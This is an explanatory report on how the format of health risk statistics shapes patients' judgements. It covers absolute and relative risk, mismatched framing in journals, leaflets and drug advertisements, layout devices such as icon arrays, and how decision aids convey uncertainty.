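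Absolute figures can also influence judgement. Benda and colleagues report two findings in Part 2 in which people worried less about side effects when shown a baseline risk and an increase ("10 in 100, plus 3 more") than when shown both totals ("10 in 100" and "13 in 100"). So "1 extra bleed per 100" may alarm readers less than a rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. An aid could favour a drug by using the first form for bleeding and the second for strokes, and still meet a rule requiring absolute risks.

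### Survival and death

The size of a relative change also depends on whether the writer counts the people who have the outcome or the people who avoid it. With the invented drug, the risk of a stroke within five years falls from 4 to 3 in 100, a relative reduction of 25%. The chance of avoiding a stroke rises from 96 to 97 in 100, a relative increase of about 1%. The absolute difference is one person in 100 in both cases.

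The choice between absolute and relative risk affects readers even when they see the absolute rates. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that more people choose a treatment when its benefit is shown as a fall in a bad outcome, such as deaths dropping from 10% to 5%, than when it is shown as a rise in a good one, such as survival going from 90% to 95%. This is probably because people compare the numbers as ratios, so going from 10 to 5 looks like a halving, while 90 and 95 look almost the same.

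For risky treatments such as surgery, the effect goes the other way. In *Describing treatment effects to patients*, people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery to other treatments when they saw survival rates as when they saw death rates (ratio 1.51, confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). The death rate includes people the operation itself may kill, so the negative frame draws attention to the danger of having the treatment, whereas with a preventive drug it draws attention to the danger of going without.

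A developer therefore can't correct for framing by always using the positive version or always using the negative one. The obvious remedy is to give both, which is an enhancing criterion in IPDAS 5.0. For the drug, that means writing that 3 in 100 people have a stroke and 97 do not.

### The 1995 pill scare

The best-known case of a relative risk influencing behaviour outside an experiment comes from Britain. In October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the government, warned that contraceptive pills containing desogestrel or gestodene carried about twice the risk of venous blood clots that older pills did. News reports repeated the claim that the risk doubled. The estimated absolute risk rose from about 15 to about 30 cases per 100,000 women a year.

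Many women stopped taking the pill. The number of abortions in England and Wales had been falling for several years, but in 1996 it rose by about 13,000. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either kind of pill, so women who stopped because they feared a clot and then became pregnant had increased their risk.

We can't tell how much of this was due to the format, because no comparison group heard "one more case in 7,000". An urgent official warning would have frightened people in any wording. The relative figure was also useful to women choosing between two equally effective pills, who had good reason to prefer the one with half the risk. The absolute figures mattered most to women thinking of giving up the pill altogether, because they had to weigh a small risk of clots against the chance of an unwanted pregnancy.

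### The case for keeping relative risk

Absolute figures have a weakness of their own, which is that they apply only to people with a similar baseline risk. Relative effects often transfer better. If the invented drug prevents a quarter of strokes in every group, three groups of patients could expect the following over five years:

| Stroke risk without the drug | Stroke risk with the drug | Strokes prevented | NNT |
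|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 | 15 in 1,000 | 5 per 1,000 | 200 |
| 40 in 1,000 | 30 in 1,000 | 10 per 1,000 | 100 |
| 200 in 1,000 | 150 in 1,000 | 50 per 1,000 | 20 |

Suppose the drug causes 10 extra bleeds per 1,000 people in all three groups. The low-risk patients then suffer two extra bleeds for every stroke prevented, while the high-risk patients suffer one for every five strokes prevented. A leaflet that gave only the trial's average, 1 fewer stroke per 100, would mislead both groups. Anyone who prepares an aid or personalises its estimates needs the relative reduction to calculate the right figures from each group's baseline risk.

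The assumption of a constant relative effect still needs checking for each treatment. It also can't hold for both an outcome and its absence. In relative terms, the drug raises the chance of staying free of stroke by about 1% in the middle group and about 6% in the high-risk group.

The usual reply is that writers may give the relative risk if they also give the baseline, and giving the baseline does help. In experiments, 1,234 lay people saw a baseline risk and a relative change and judged the resulting risk. They did better when the baseline was a frequency, such as 4 in 100, than when it was a percentage. "A 4% risk, reduced by 25%" contains two percentages of different things, and readers can easily subtract one from the other.

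Relative risk reductions remain persuasive when readers are also given the baseline risk. Benda and colleagues found that relative reductions strengthened people's intentions even alongside other statistics. In one high-credibility finding, adding the relative reduction to a pair of absolute percentages made the treatment seem more effective, although readers could already have calculated the reduction from those percentages.

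It is hard to judge whether that extra enthusiasm is a mistake, because nobody can say how impressive one fewer stroke in 100 ought to seem. Akl and colleagues concluded only that it is uncertain whether relative figures help people choose in line with their values. They argue more firmly that readers need absolute figures to weigh benefits fairly against harms. That favours showing patients the event rates for people like them, and using the relative risk mainly to calculate those rates.

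## How often are benefits and harms given in unequal formats?

Giving benefits and harms in different formats can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. Describing the invented drug as causing "25% fewer strokes" but "one more bleed per 100 people" makes it look better. "One fewer stroke per 100 people, but double the risk of serious bleeding" describes the same drug and makes taking it sound reckless.

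Writers can also leave the harms out. Researchers have found both unequal formats and missing harms in journals, guidelines and leaflets, and advertisements have a different form of the problem.

### Medical journals

Sedrakyan and Shih (2007) provide the most direct count of mismatched framing, in *Improving depiction of benefits and harms*. They examined systematic reviews, which pool the results of earlier studies. The reviews came from the Lancet, JAMA and the BMJ, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, a protocol for a later project. Of the reviews that reported both benefits and harms, one in three used different measures for the two. Sedrakyan and Shih described the results as preliminary. Their figure counts any difference in measure, so it doesn't show how often the mismatch favoured the treatment.

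Other audits checked only whether readers can find the absolute risks behind a relative figure. In *Ratio measures in leading medical journals*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2006) examined 222 articles from six journals, published between June 2003 and May 2004. For each article, they took the first ratio in the abstract and searched for the absolute risks behind it.

| Location of the absolute risks | Articles | Share |
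|---|---|---|
| In the abstract | 72 | 32% |
| Elsewhere in the article | 72 | 32% |
| Nowhere, but the coders could calculate them | 49 | 22% |
| Nowhere, and the coders could not calculate them | 29 | 13% |

Schwartz and colleagues chose journals with a reputation for quality and regarded this as a best case. They also included only study designs from which absolute risk can be calculated directly.

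Since 2010, the CONSORT reporting standards for randomised trials have recommended giving both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes such as having a stroke. *Adherence in leading medical journals to the CONSORT 2010 statement* (Nunan, Watts and colleagues, 2022) covers 258 trials from 2019 in five journals that endorsed CONSORT. Only 53 trials (20.5%) gave both. The share was 47% in the BMJ and JAMA, which endorsed the standards more strictly, and between 12% and 14% in the other three.

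The problem is even worse in abstracts. *Outcome measures reported in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* covers 334 abstracts from five leading journals in 2016. Of these, 169 gave only a relative measure, 92 gave only an absolute measure, and 8 gave both. Stang and Rothman (2023) used text-mining software in *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021*. Among about 12,400 abstracts from 2015 to 2021 that gave an effect estimate for a yes-or-no outcome, 2.7% gave both kinds. That figure is probably too low, because the software looked for formal measures such as a risk difference. An abstract that gave a relative risk and the stroke rates in the two groups, 3% and 4%, would count as relative only, even though readers could subtract one rate from the other to get the absolute difference.

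Framing is mismatched when the benefit appears only as a relative figure and the harms as plain counts. Often the harms don't appear at all. *Spin on adverse effects in abstracts of systematic reviews of orthodontic interventions* cites an overview in which 47% of 552 trial abstracts reported any harms before CONSORT issued an extension on harms in 2004, and 54% of 1,201 did afterwards. Full articles have gaps too. Reuters Health (2009) described a review of trials published in six major general journals in 2006, in which many of the trials reported harms only partially or not at all.

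### Screening guidelines, leaflets and invitations

Guidelines on cancer screening seem at least as uneven. Researchers rated 55 recommendations from 32 American guidelines on preventing or detecting five common cancers. Only 17 gave absolute effects for both benefits and harms. Another 30 presented them asymmetrically, and 8 were incomplete.

*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives an example from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening. The Task Force reported that sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel with a flexible or rigid tube, "reduced the risk of death by 59%". It gave the chance that a rigid instrument perforates the bowel as about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 examinations. Readers can't weigh those two numbers without knowing how many people would have died unscreened. A rule about numbers would not catch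 the asymmetry in wording that the same article describes, in which writers tend to present harms as "risks", often with remarks about uncertainty, and benefits as things that will happen.

Leaflets for the public omit more. *Communicating the Benefits and Harms of Colorectal Cancer Screening* evaluated 28 leaflets and 13 booklets from Germany. None of them covered overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have caused trouble. Three leaflets and one booklet gave the benefit of colonoscopy as a relative reduction, in phrases such as "80% of all CRC [colorectal cancer] is preventable", with no absolute figure.

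Materials on the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, were more mixed. *Systematic evaluation of written health information on PSA based screening in Germany* covers 14 leaflets and booklets. Six gave numbers for the benefits and eight for the risks. The reviewers found partly mismatched framing in four: two gave a relative benefit and no numbers for harms, and two gave absolute harms and no numbers for benefits. The slant ran in both directions, but four documents are too few to show much about how common either is.

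*Are benefits and harms in mammography screening given equal attention* reports a study of 143 scientific articles on breast screening, of which 137 mentioned benefits and 89 mentioned harms. It also found that many authors, especially those who worked in screening, played down or rejected overdiagnosis and the needless treatment that follows from it. The article cites earlier studies, including work by the Danish researchers Karsten Jørgensen and Peter Gøtzsche, that found screening invitations, information material and newspaper reports biased in favour of screening. It explains this bias by arguing that people who write invitations take their view from the literature. That is plausible, but organisers of a screening programme also want people to attend, and a similar slant in both places doesn't show which cause matters more.

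### Drug advertisements

American consumer drug advertisements have almost the opposite fault from the German bowel-screening leaflets. Companies must by law disclose the harms, but they leave out the size of the benefit. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, quotes the slogan "Just one and heartburn's done" and reports that Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch complain that such advertisements give no data on how well the drugs work. Readers therefore have no way to compare the confident promise with the dense list of side effects.

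Advertisements aimed at doctors contain more data but seldom present it in a useful form. *Quality of claims, references and the presentation of risk results* cites an Australian study of advertisements in medical journals. Of the advertisements that reported quantitative outcomes, 7% gave a relative risk reduction and none gave an absolute risk reduction or a number needed to treat. An American analysis of 33 journal advertisements also found none that gave a number needed to treat.

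### The drug facts box

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch designed a remedy, the drug facts box, which presents a drug's benefits and harms in one table. Modelled on the nutrition label on packaged food, it shows what happened to trial participants who took the drug and to those who did not, along with the most common side effects. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* describes the box for Lunesta, a sleeping pill. People on the drug took 30 minutes to fall asleep, compared with 45 minutes for people on a placebo.

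The three researchers tested the idea in two randomised trials published in 2009. Participants saw printed advertisements for two drugs with invented names and real data. One group's advertisements came with facts boxes, and the other's came with the standard summary of risks. Participants were between 35 and 70 and replied by post, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website that also gives the sample sizes.

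| Trial | Measure | Facts box | Standard summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn drugs, 231 people | Recognised that one drug was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Heartburn drugs, 231 people | Chose the better drug | 68% | about 30% |
| Heart drugs, 219 people | Knew how much a statin lowered the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

In the heart trial, 65% of people given the standard summary overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold. Without a number, they seem to have assumed that a drug worth advertising must help most people who take it.

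These differences are very large, but the trials compared giving people data on the benefit with giving them none. To isolate the effect of matching the formats, the trials would have needed a third group that saw the benefit as a relative reduction and the harms as absolute risks. The results support giving people numbers for both benefits and harms, but they don't show how much of the gain came from using the same format.

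An advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unanimously recommended that the agency require facts boxes in print advertisements and package inserts. Woloshin pointed out that this would take an act of Congress.

### What the advertising rules require

American rules deal mainly with how much risk information an advertisement contains. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate "Adequate Provision" Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes them. A print advertisement must carry a "brief summary" of side effects and contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug), which can run to several pages. Under the "adequate provision" standard, a television or radio advertisement needs only a "major statement" of the main risks if it tells people where to find the rest, such as on a website or by phone. The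 standard dates from 1969, but television advertising became practical only in 1997, when the FDA explained how companies could meet it.

In 2010 the FDA also proposed that broadcasters present the major statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". It published a final rule on the statement in November 2023, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The Trump administration wants to go much further. In September 2025 the president ordered more risk information in drug advertisements, and the government announced over 100 cease-and-desist and warning letters and thousands of other letters to companies. It also announced a plan to abolish adequate provision, which would require broadcast advertisements to contain the whole brief summary. Latham & Watkins expected the FDA to publish the proposal in December 2026 and take comments for 60 to 90 days. On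 11 November, *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (Zywicki, 2026), an opinion piece against the plan, described the rule as still in its early stages.

The government calls adequate provision a loophole that lets companies withhold vital safety information. Opponents of closing it say the full summary would make advertisements so long that companies would stop buying them. Levy and Wasserstein (2026) add in *Coming Soon* that the FDA itself once advised companies to concentrate on the most important risks in print summaries for consumers, because an exhaustive list is harder to use. But in July 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for an outright ban, arguing that no regulation could adequately deal with the harms of drug advertising.

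Listing more side effects would do little to fix mismatched framing. If an announcer reads out forty possible harms without frequencies after a slogan about the benefit, viewers still can't compare the two, and some will be frightened by harms that almost nobody suffers. The brief summary must also cover effectiveness, so the new rule could add figures for the benefit, but that depends on text the FDA had not published when the briefing appeared.

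Stang and Rothman quote the British pharmaceutical industry's code of practice, which lets companies give an absolute risk alone but never a relative risk without the absolute one. That would rule out "25% fewer strokes" on its own. It would still allow "25% fewer strokes, from 4 to 3 in 100" beside "1 more bleed per 100", and the experiments in the previous section suggest that the extra relative figure would probably still persuade people.

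Some researchers worry that absolute figures create the reverse problem, because patients may dismiss a change from 4% to 3% as trivial. Schwartz and colleagues take this concern seriously. Most doctors would consider that change an important benefit if the outcome were death from any cause within five years in fairly healthy people. Schwartz and colleagues propose showing people the absolute effects of many treatments so that people learn what a large effect looks like.

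### Intent, habit or the way trials report harms

Audits can't establish why authors chose the formats they did, but for journals the evidence points mostly to habit. Schwartz and colleagues explain that ratios are the standard measure of association in observational research. Ratios compress two risks into one number, and researchers often believe they transfer from one population to another. The gap between journals with strict and loose policies also suggests that many authors will supply absolute figures if editors insist, although those journals may differ in other ways.

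Researchers often adjust a ratio for differences between the groups, such as age, which also makes absolute risks harder to report because no simple pair of observed risks corresponds to the adjusted ratio. In the 2006 audit, abstracts gave the absolute risks for 62% of unadjusted ratios and 21% of adjusted ones.

The structure of trial reports probably explains much of the remaining mismatched framing. Researchers usually plan a trial around one main benefit and calculate a ratio for it, but list side effects as counts in each group. Someone who copies both figures into a leaflet produces the mismatch without meaning to.

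It is easier to suspect that a writer means to mislead when the writer gains from the choice of format. A drug company has an obvious reason to prefer the more impressive number, and the pattern among authors who work in breast screening suggests that professional commitment also has some influence. But someone who sincerely believes in screening may play down its harms without meaning to mislead anyone.

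### What this means for language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents, so it learns the usual ways of writing about a subject along with the facts. If medical writing tends to give benefits as percentage reductions and harms as counts, or to leave out the harms, a model may well do the same without anyone intending it.

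Abstracts could make this worse, because anyone can read them, while many full articles are behind a paywall. In the 2006 audit, 72 of the 222 articles gave the absolute risks only outside the abstract. An assistant whose search returns only the abstract has the relative reduction but not the baseline risk needed to convert it to an absolute one. It can then repeat the relative figure, look for a baseline elsewhere, or make one up.

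Later training can change these habits, for example if developers reward answers that give event rates for both benefits and harms. The audits in this section examined human writing, so they don't show how much of the pattern remains in a finished assistant. Tests of chatbot answers can reveal a slant, but they can't identify its source alone. To trace it, researchers could give a model two versions of the same source, one with matched formats and one with mismatched formats, and compare the answers. To test the influence of training, they would need to train two copies of a model further, each on one version of a large set of medical texts.

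## Which layouts help people compare options evenly?

Presenting benefits and harms in the same format removes one source of slant, but the layout can introduce others. Even with every event rate in absolute terms, readers can misjudge a treatment if the rates refer to groups of different sizes or the side effects come last.

### Denominators and time frames

Suppose a leaflet gives the risk of a stroke on the invented drug as 3 in 100 and the risk of a serious bleed as 20 in 1,000. Bleeding is rarer, but it can look more common because 20 is larger than 3. Psychologists call this mistake denominator neglect, because people notice how many are affected and pay too little attention to the size of the group (the denominator). In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when they read that it kills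 24.14 of every 100, even though the second death rate is nearly twice as high.

The remedy is a common denominator, the same group size for every number. This is harder with rare harms, because a side effect that affects 3 people in 10,000 becomes 0.03 people in 100. The writer then has to use 10,000 throughout and report 400 strokes without the drug and 300 with it. Larger numerators may make everything look more common, though the evidence conflicts. Benda and colleagues found one study in which people worried less about rare side effects when the risks were given per 100 rather than per 1,000, and another in which the denominator made no difference.

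The "1 in X" format changes the denominator with every number. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, the same risk seemed 11 points higher as "x in 100" than as a percentage, 13 points higher as "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher as "1 in x". The smaller gaps may not be general, because *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a 2025 review by Ancker, Benda and colleagues from the Making Numbers Meaningful project, found strong evidence that percentages and rates per 100 feel the same. But in 16 of the review's 22 findings on "1 in X", that format raised perceived risk or worry. In a 2025 experiment, *From numerical to empathy*, "1 in X" raised people's estimates of small chances and lowered their estimates of large ones. An aid that used it for a common benefit and a rare harm would therefore make the benefit seem less likely and the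 harm more likely.

Percentages also allow even comparisons because they share a denominator of 100. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that people calculate a difference more easily from "25 in 100" and "5 in 100" than from percentages or "1 in X". In one large study of drug facts boxes, however, people answered questions about differences better with percentages. Using one format consistently probably matters more than whether an aid uses percentages or "X in 100".

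Unequal time frames distort a comparison just as unequal groups do. The invented drug prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 people over five years and causes 10 extra bleeds. If the bleeds occur at a steady rate, a leaflet could accurately report "10 fewer strokes per 1,000 over five years" and "2 extra bleeds per 1,000 each year", and the harm would look a fifth of its real size. The case for a common time frame rests more on this arithmetic than on experiments. Benda and colleagues found only one study that varied the period, and it was about help with stopping smoking, where the result itself worsens over time as people relapse.

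Developers usually follow the rule to keep to one denominator, but most don't mention a time frame. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* (Richter, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) examined 198 Dutch aids. Of the 153 that gave frequencies such as "10 out of 100", 126 kept to one denominator. Only 68 of the 198 mentioned a time frame.

### Icon arrays and equal scales

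An icon array, also called a pictograph, is a grid with one symbol for each person, marked to show who is affected. The grids below show 100 people who don't take the invented drug and 100 who do, over five years. S is a person who has a stroke, B is a person who has a serious bleed, and a dot is a person who has neither. For simplicity, nobody has both.

```
Without the drug         With the drug

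S S S S B . . . . .      S S S B B . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . . .
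. . . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . . .
```

The drug turns one S into a B, and 95 people have neither event in either grid. The dots for those 95 people are essential because they show the change in proportion to the whole group. If a designer drew only the four people who have a stroke without the drug and the three who have one with it, readers would see only that strokes fell by a quarter. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that differences look larger in such numerator-only graphics than in graphics of the whole group, and that numerator-only graphics make people more willing to act.

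Bar charts also need equal scales. If strokes fall from 4 in 100 people to 3 in 100, the bar drops from 80% of the chart's height to 60% on an axis that stops at 5 in 100, but only from 4% to 3% on an axis that runs to 100. An aid that used the short axis for strokes and the long one for bleeds would make the benefit look much larger than the harm, which is why IPDAS asks for equal scales.

Zikmund-Fisher, Ubel and colleagues (2008), in *Communicating side effect risks in a tamoxifen prophylaxis decision aid*, tested icon arrays with 631 women at raised risk of breast cancer. The women used an online aid about tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent a first breast cancer, and saw their own estimated risks of five side effects. The researchers randomly varied whether the aid showed these risks as numbers or icon arrays, gave total risks or highlighted the extra risk from the drug, and counted per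 100 or per 1,000. Highlighting the extra risk made side effects seem less likely. Women who saw the extra risk only as numbers in text understood it poorly, and adding icon arrays significantly improved comprehension. But arrays may not stop highlighting from changing how people judge the risks, because Benda and colleagues found that highlighting the extra risk lowered people's worry even when the risks appeared as arrays.

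Much of the enthusiasm for icon arrays comes from research on people with low numeracy, who struggle to understand and use numbers. In 2008, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mirta Galesic surveyed national samples in the United States and Germany about treatments that worked equally well but had unequal numbers of treated and untreated patients. For example, if 5 of 100 treated patients die and 80 of 800 untreated ones do, the treatment halves the death rate, but someone who compares 5 with 80 will think it does far more. Participants, especially those with low numeracy, made this kind of mistake, and icon arrays eliminated it. Garcia-Retamero and Edward Cokely later reviewed 36 publications with 27,885 participants and, according to a University of Oklahoma press release, concluded that well-designed visual aids tend to be highly effective.

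Other results are less encouraging:

- *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* cites a study of cancer screening in which people understood fact boxes with numbers as well as fact boxes with icon arrays.
- One research team found in one study that people answered questions better with icon arrays than with numbers, and in another that a table of numbers was better. Benda and colleagues therefore call the evidence on this point inconsistent.
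- *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* finds little evidence that arrays beat other graphs for people with low numeracy. It cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for those on low incomes, understood bar graphs better.

The claim in *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) that icon arrays improve understanding "across diverse populations" is therefore too strong. It is safest to show an array alongside the numbers rather than in place of them, because Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that adding graphics helps people calculate differences. Even whole-group arrays are not perfectly neutral, since there is moderate evidence that people shown a pair of them are more willing to act than people shown only numbers.

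Developers should use the same graphic for every option. *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* reports an experiment in which people understood less when some of the information was in numbers and some in graphs, and tended to favour the options shown in graphs. Asking people which format they like doesn't help much. In *The Lure of Beauty*, 50 of 80 people offered a choice took the graph, and people chose largely by how attractive the format was rather than by what they could understand.

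### The order of risks and benefits

Most studies of presentation order suggest that people give more weight to what they read last. In *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases* (2010), Ubel, Smith and colleagues gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer an aid about tamoxifen and randomly varied several of its features. Women who learned about the drug's risks first thought more favourably of it than women who were given the same facts but learned about its benefits first.

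The effect disappeared among women who also received information about their chances of getting other diseases. These figures may have given the women something to compare the drug's effects with, so that they relied less on whatever they had just read. One trial is not enough to prove that such comparisons prevent the effect, and a long list of other diseases could also make breast cancer seem less important.

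An earlier experiment, published in 2002, found the same bias with a different drug. People who read about aspirin for a narrowed neck artery lowered their opinion of it more when the risks came after the benefits. But in a study of 389 people who watched videos about a medicine, those who were comfortable with numbers judged it more negatively when the side effects came first. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence on order as weak. Order seems to matter in some aids, but developers can't confidently predict which order will favor a treatment.

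A table should help people compare options because they can look back and forth, but they still read it in some order. *Understanding the effect of information presentation order* reports two studies (108 and 44 participants) of tables that put risks and benefits either side by side or one above the other. Eye-tracking showed that people tended to read all of one set before turning to the other, and switched less often when one set was above the other. Side-by-side columns therefore seem to encourage comparison somewhat more, although where people looked did not reliably predict how they rated the treatment.

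### Leaving an option out

Omitting an option is the strongest form of imbalance, because readers can't compare an option they don't know exists, whereas they can in principle work out the right comparison from mismatched denominators or a misleading chart. For example, an aid for low-risk prostate cancer that covers only surgery and radiotherapy could use icon arrays, equal scales and one denominator throughout, and still lead every reader to a treatment that many would refuse if they knew about active surveillance.

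Including the option of no treatment also gives readers a baseline. If an aid compared only two drugs, and 3 in 100 people had a stroke on each, readers could not tell that 4 in 100 would have one without either drug. Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *Providing information about options in patient decision aids*, point out that in most jurisdictions informed consent requires clinicians to ensure that patients understand all the available options, including doing nothing. They want aids to explain how the condition is likely to develop without treatment.

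Griffith, Fichter and colleagues (2008), in *Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?*, compared two versions of a 35-minute video on bowel cancer screening, one with and one without clips of two men talking about their own decisions. One man, a doctor, had chosen screening because it gave him one less thing to worry about. The other, a health researcher, had decided against it because halving a very small chance of death was not worth the trouble to him.

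| Measure | With the clips (57 people) | Without the clips (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Called the video balanced | 16% | 16% |
| Average balance score (1 = strongly for screening, 3 = neutral) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Clarity about benefits, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Clarity about downsides, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Overall rating, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Interest in screening, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Knowledge, out of 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

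The clips made the video seem slightly less slanted but also less clear, and interest and knowledge hardly differed. This is weak evidence that including a "no test" option has no effect on choices. The researchers assigned people by sex and availability, not at random, and 72% of participants were already up to date with screening. More importantly, both versions told viewers that they first had to decide whether to be screened at all, so the study tested the effect of under two minutes of personal endorsement, not of omitting an option. A small randomised trial by the same group, *The effect of offering different numbers of colorectal cancer screening test options*, compared aids offering five tests with aids offering two. The number of tests made no difference to interest in screening, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because both aids dealt with the choice between tests.

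### Side-by-side tables and what users call balanced

Griffith and colleagues' video had the lowest score among ten studies that Abhyankar and colleagues collected in 2013. In each study, at least ten users rated the balance of an aid, usually on a five-point scale. The table shows the share of users who found each aid completely balanced.

| Decision | Users | Called it balanced | Side-by-side display |
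|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer screening (video) | 106 | 16% | Unclear |
| Bowel cancer screening | 334 | 48% | No |
| Low back pain | 239 | 56% | Unclear |
| Mammography at 40 | 117 | 57% | No |
| Prenatal testing | 38 | 71% | Yes |
| Preventing heart disease | 16 | 80% | Yes |
| Rising tumour marker after ovarian cancer | 19 | 89% | Yes |
| PSA test for prostate cancer | 468 | 94% | Yes |
| Radiotherapy for prostate cancer | 150 | 95% | Yes |
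| Prostate cancer treatment | 153 | 96% | Yes |

Every aid with a side-by-side display scored higher than every aid not confirmed to have one, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001). But the studies compared different aids for different decisions, and nobody randomly assigned the display. Three of the four low scores came from bowel and breast screening, where users may have noticed that the evidence or the developers favoured the test. A fair trial would present the same content in two layouts.

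Six of the aids had a side-by-side display, but two of these displays gave arguments and descriptions without systematically comparing the chances of each outcome. Those two aids scored about as well as the four with numbers. A two-column layout may therefore look fair whatever it contains. A developer could fill one column with trivial drawbacks and the other with serious ones, or include only outcomes where the favoured option does well.

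Users' ratings can't measure this kind of bias, because users can only judge what they see. Someone who has never heard of active surveillance won't notice that it is missing, and someone who already wants surgery may find a leaflet that favours surgery reasonable. Users may also unfairly mark down an honest aid for leaning towards an option that the evidence strongly supports.

It is also uncertain whether tables improve understanding. Benda and colleagues found conflicting results across studies that compared tables with sentences giving the same numbers. In one study, adding instructions on how to read the table helped.

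Few researchers have run experiments that test directly for bias, as Ubel and colleagues did. Of the 64 articles that Martin and colleagues reviewed in 2021, 42 measured balance by methods in line with the IPDAS criteria, and 8 examined mechanisms that could introduce bias. Omissions need a different check, in which someone who knows the subject compares the aid with a full list of options and outcomes.

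### What works in text and in speech

An AI assistant can apply some of these devices in any conversation, but others need a screen.

| Device | Written chat | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| All options, including no treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Common denominator and time frame | Yes | Yes |
| Side-by-side table | Yes, if the app displays tables | No, but the assistant can pair the numbers for each outcome |
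| Icon array | Yes, as an image or a grid of characters | No, but the assistant can mention the people who are unaffected |
| Equal scales | Only if it draws charts | Not needed |

A short table is more reliable than a grid of characters like the one above. The grid can break up on a narrow phone screen, and software that reads text aloud for blind users may read out every dot.

When speaking, an assistant should give the figures for both options together, because a listener has to remember one number while waiting for the next. For the invented drug, it could say that out of 100 people over five years, 4 have a stroke without the drug and 3 with it, 1 has a serious bleed without it and 2 with it, and 95 have neither, with or without the drug. This accounts for all 100 people and avoids ending on either the benefit or the harm. These experiments used pages, screens and videos, so it is unclear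 how well the advice works when people only listen.

Unlike a leaflet, a conversation can also spread the figures for one decision across several messages. A user may ask about strokes and then, ten minutes later, about bleeding, and the assistant may answer "3 in 100 over five years" the first time and "1 in 250 a year" the second. Both answers are accurate, but the user can't easily compare them. To keep the comparison even, the assistant has to reuse the denominator and time frame from its earlier answer, or repeat the stroke figures when it gives the bleeding figures.

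## How should a decision aid show uncertainty and weak evidence?

An aid can use one denominator and one time frame throughout and still present a guess as if it were a measurement. Suppose a leaflet states that 3 in 100 people on the invented drug have a stroke within five years. Even if that figure is exactly right, chance remains, because nobody can tell whether a particular reader will be among the 3. The figure is also imprecise because the trials included a limited number of people, so the true rate could be 2 in 100 or 5 in 100. Weak evidence is a separate problem. The studies may be wrong in ways the numbers don't reveal, for instance if the manufacturer published only the trials that went well. A larger trial reduces imprecision, but it can't remove chance, and its result can still be wrong if the trial is badly run.

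### Confidence intervals

Researchers express imprecision with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If they repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Loosely speaking, the interval shows which values fit the data reasonably well. The table gives 95% intervals for two imaginary trials of the stroke drug that had the same headline result.

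| People in each group | Strokes per 100 without the drug | Strokes per 100 with the drug | Difference per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 (3 to 6) | 3 (2 to 5) | 1 fewer (3 fewer to 1 more) |
| 10,000 | 4 (3.6 to 4.4) | 3 (2.7 to 3.3) | 1 fewer (0.5 to 1.5 fewer) |

The small trial's results don't rule out that the drug causes strokes, while the large trial's results show that it prevents some. A leaflet that gave only the middle of each trial's range of estimates would read the same in both cases.

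Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on the question. *Core GRADE* (2025), a methods paper for reviewers, distinguishes between asking whether a treatment has any effect and asking whether the effect is large enough to matter to patients. If patients thought one fewer stroke per 100 was the smallest benefit worth having, even the large trial would not settle whether the effect was large enough.

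### GRADE ratings

A confidence interval covers only random error. To account for other problems, many reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating how far to trust the evidence on each outcome. The review *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines* uses GRADE and lists five reasons for doubt: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, studies of a somewhat different question, imprecision, and unpublished findings. The definitions in the table follow *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, and the wording follows *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*.

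| Certainty | The true effect | Wording for the stroke drug |
|---|---|---|
| High | Lies close to the estimate | The drug reduces strokes |
| Moderate | Is probably close, but could differ substantially | The drug probably reduces strokes |
| Low | May differ substantially | The drug may reduce strokes |
| Very low | Probably differs substantially | The drug's effect on strokes is very uncertain |

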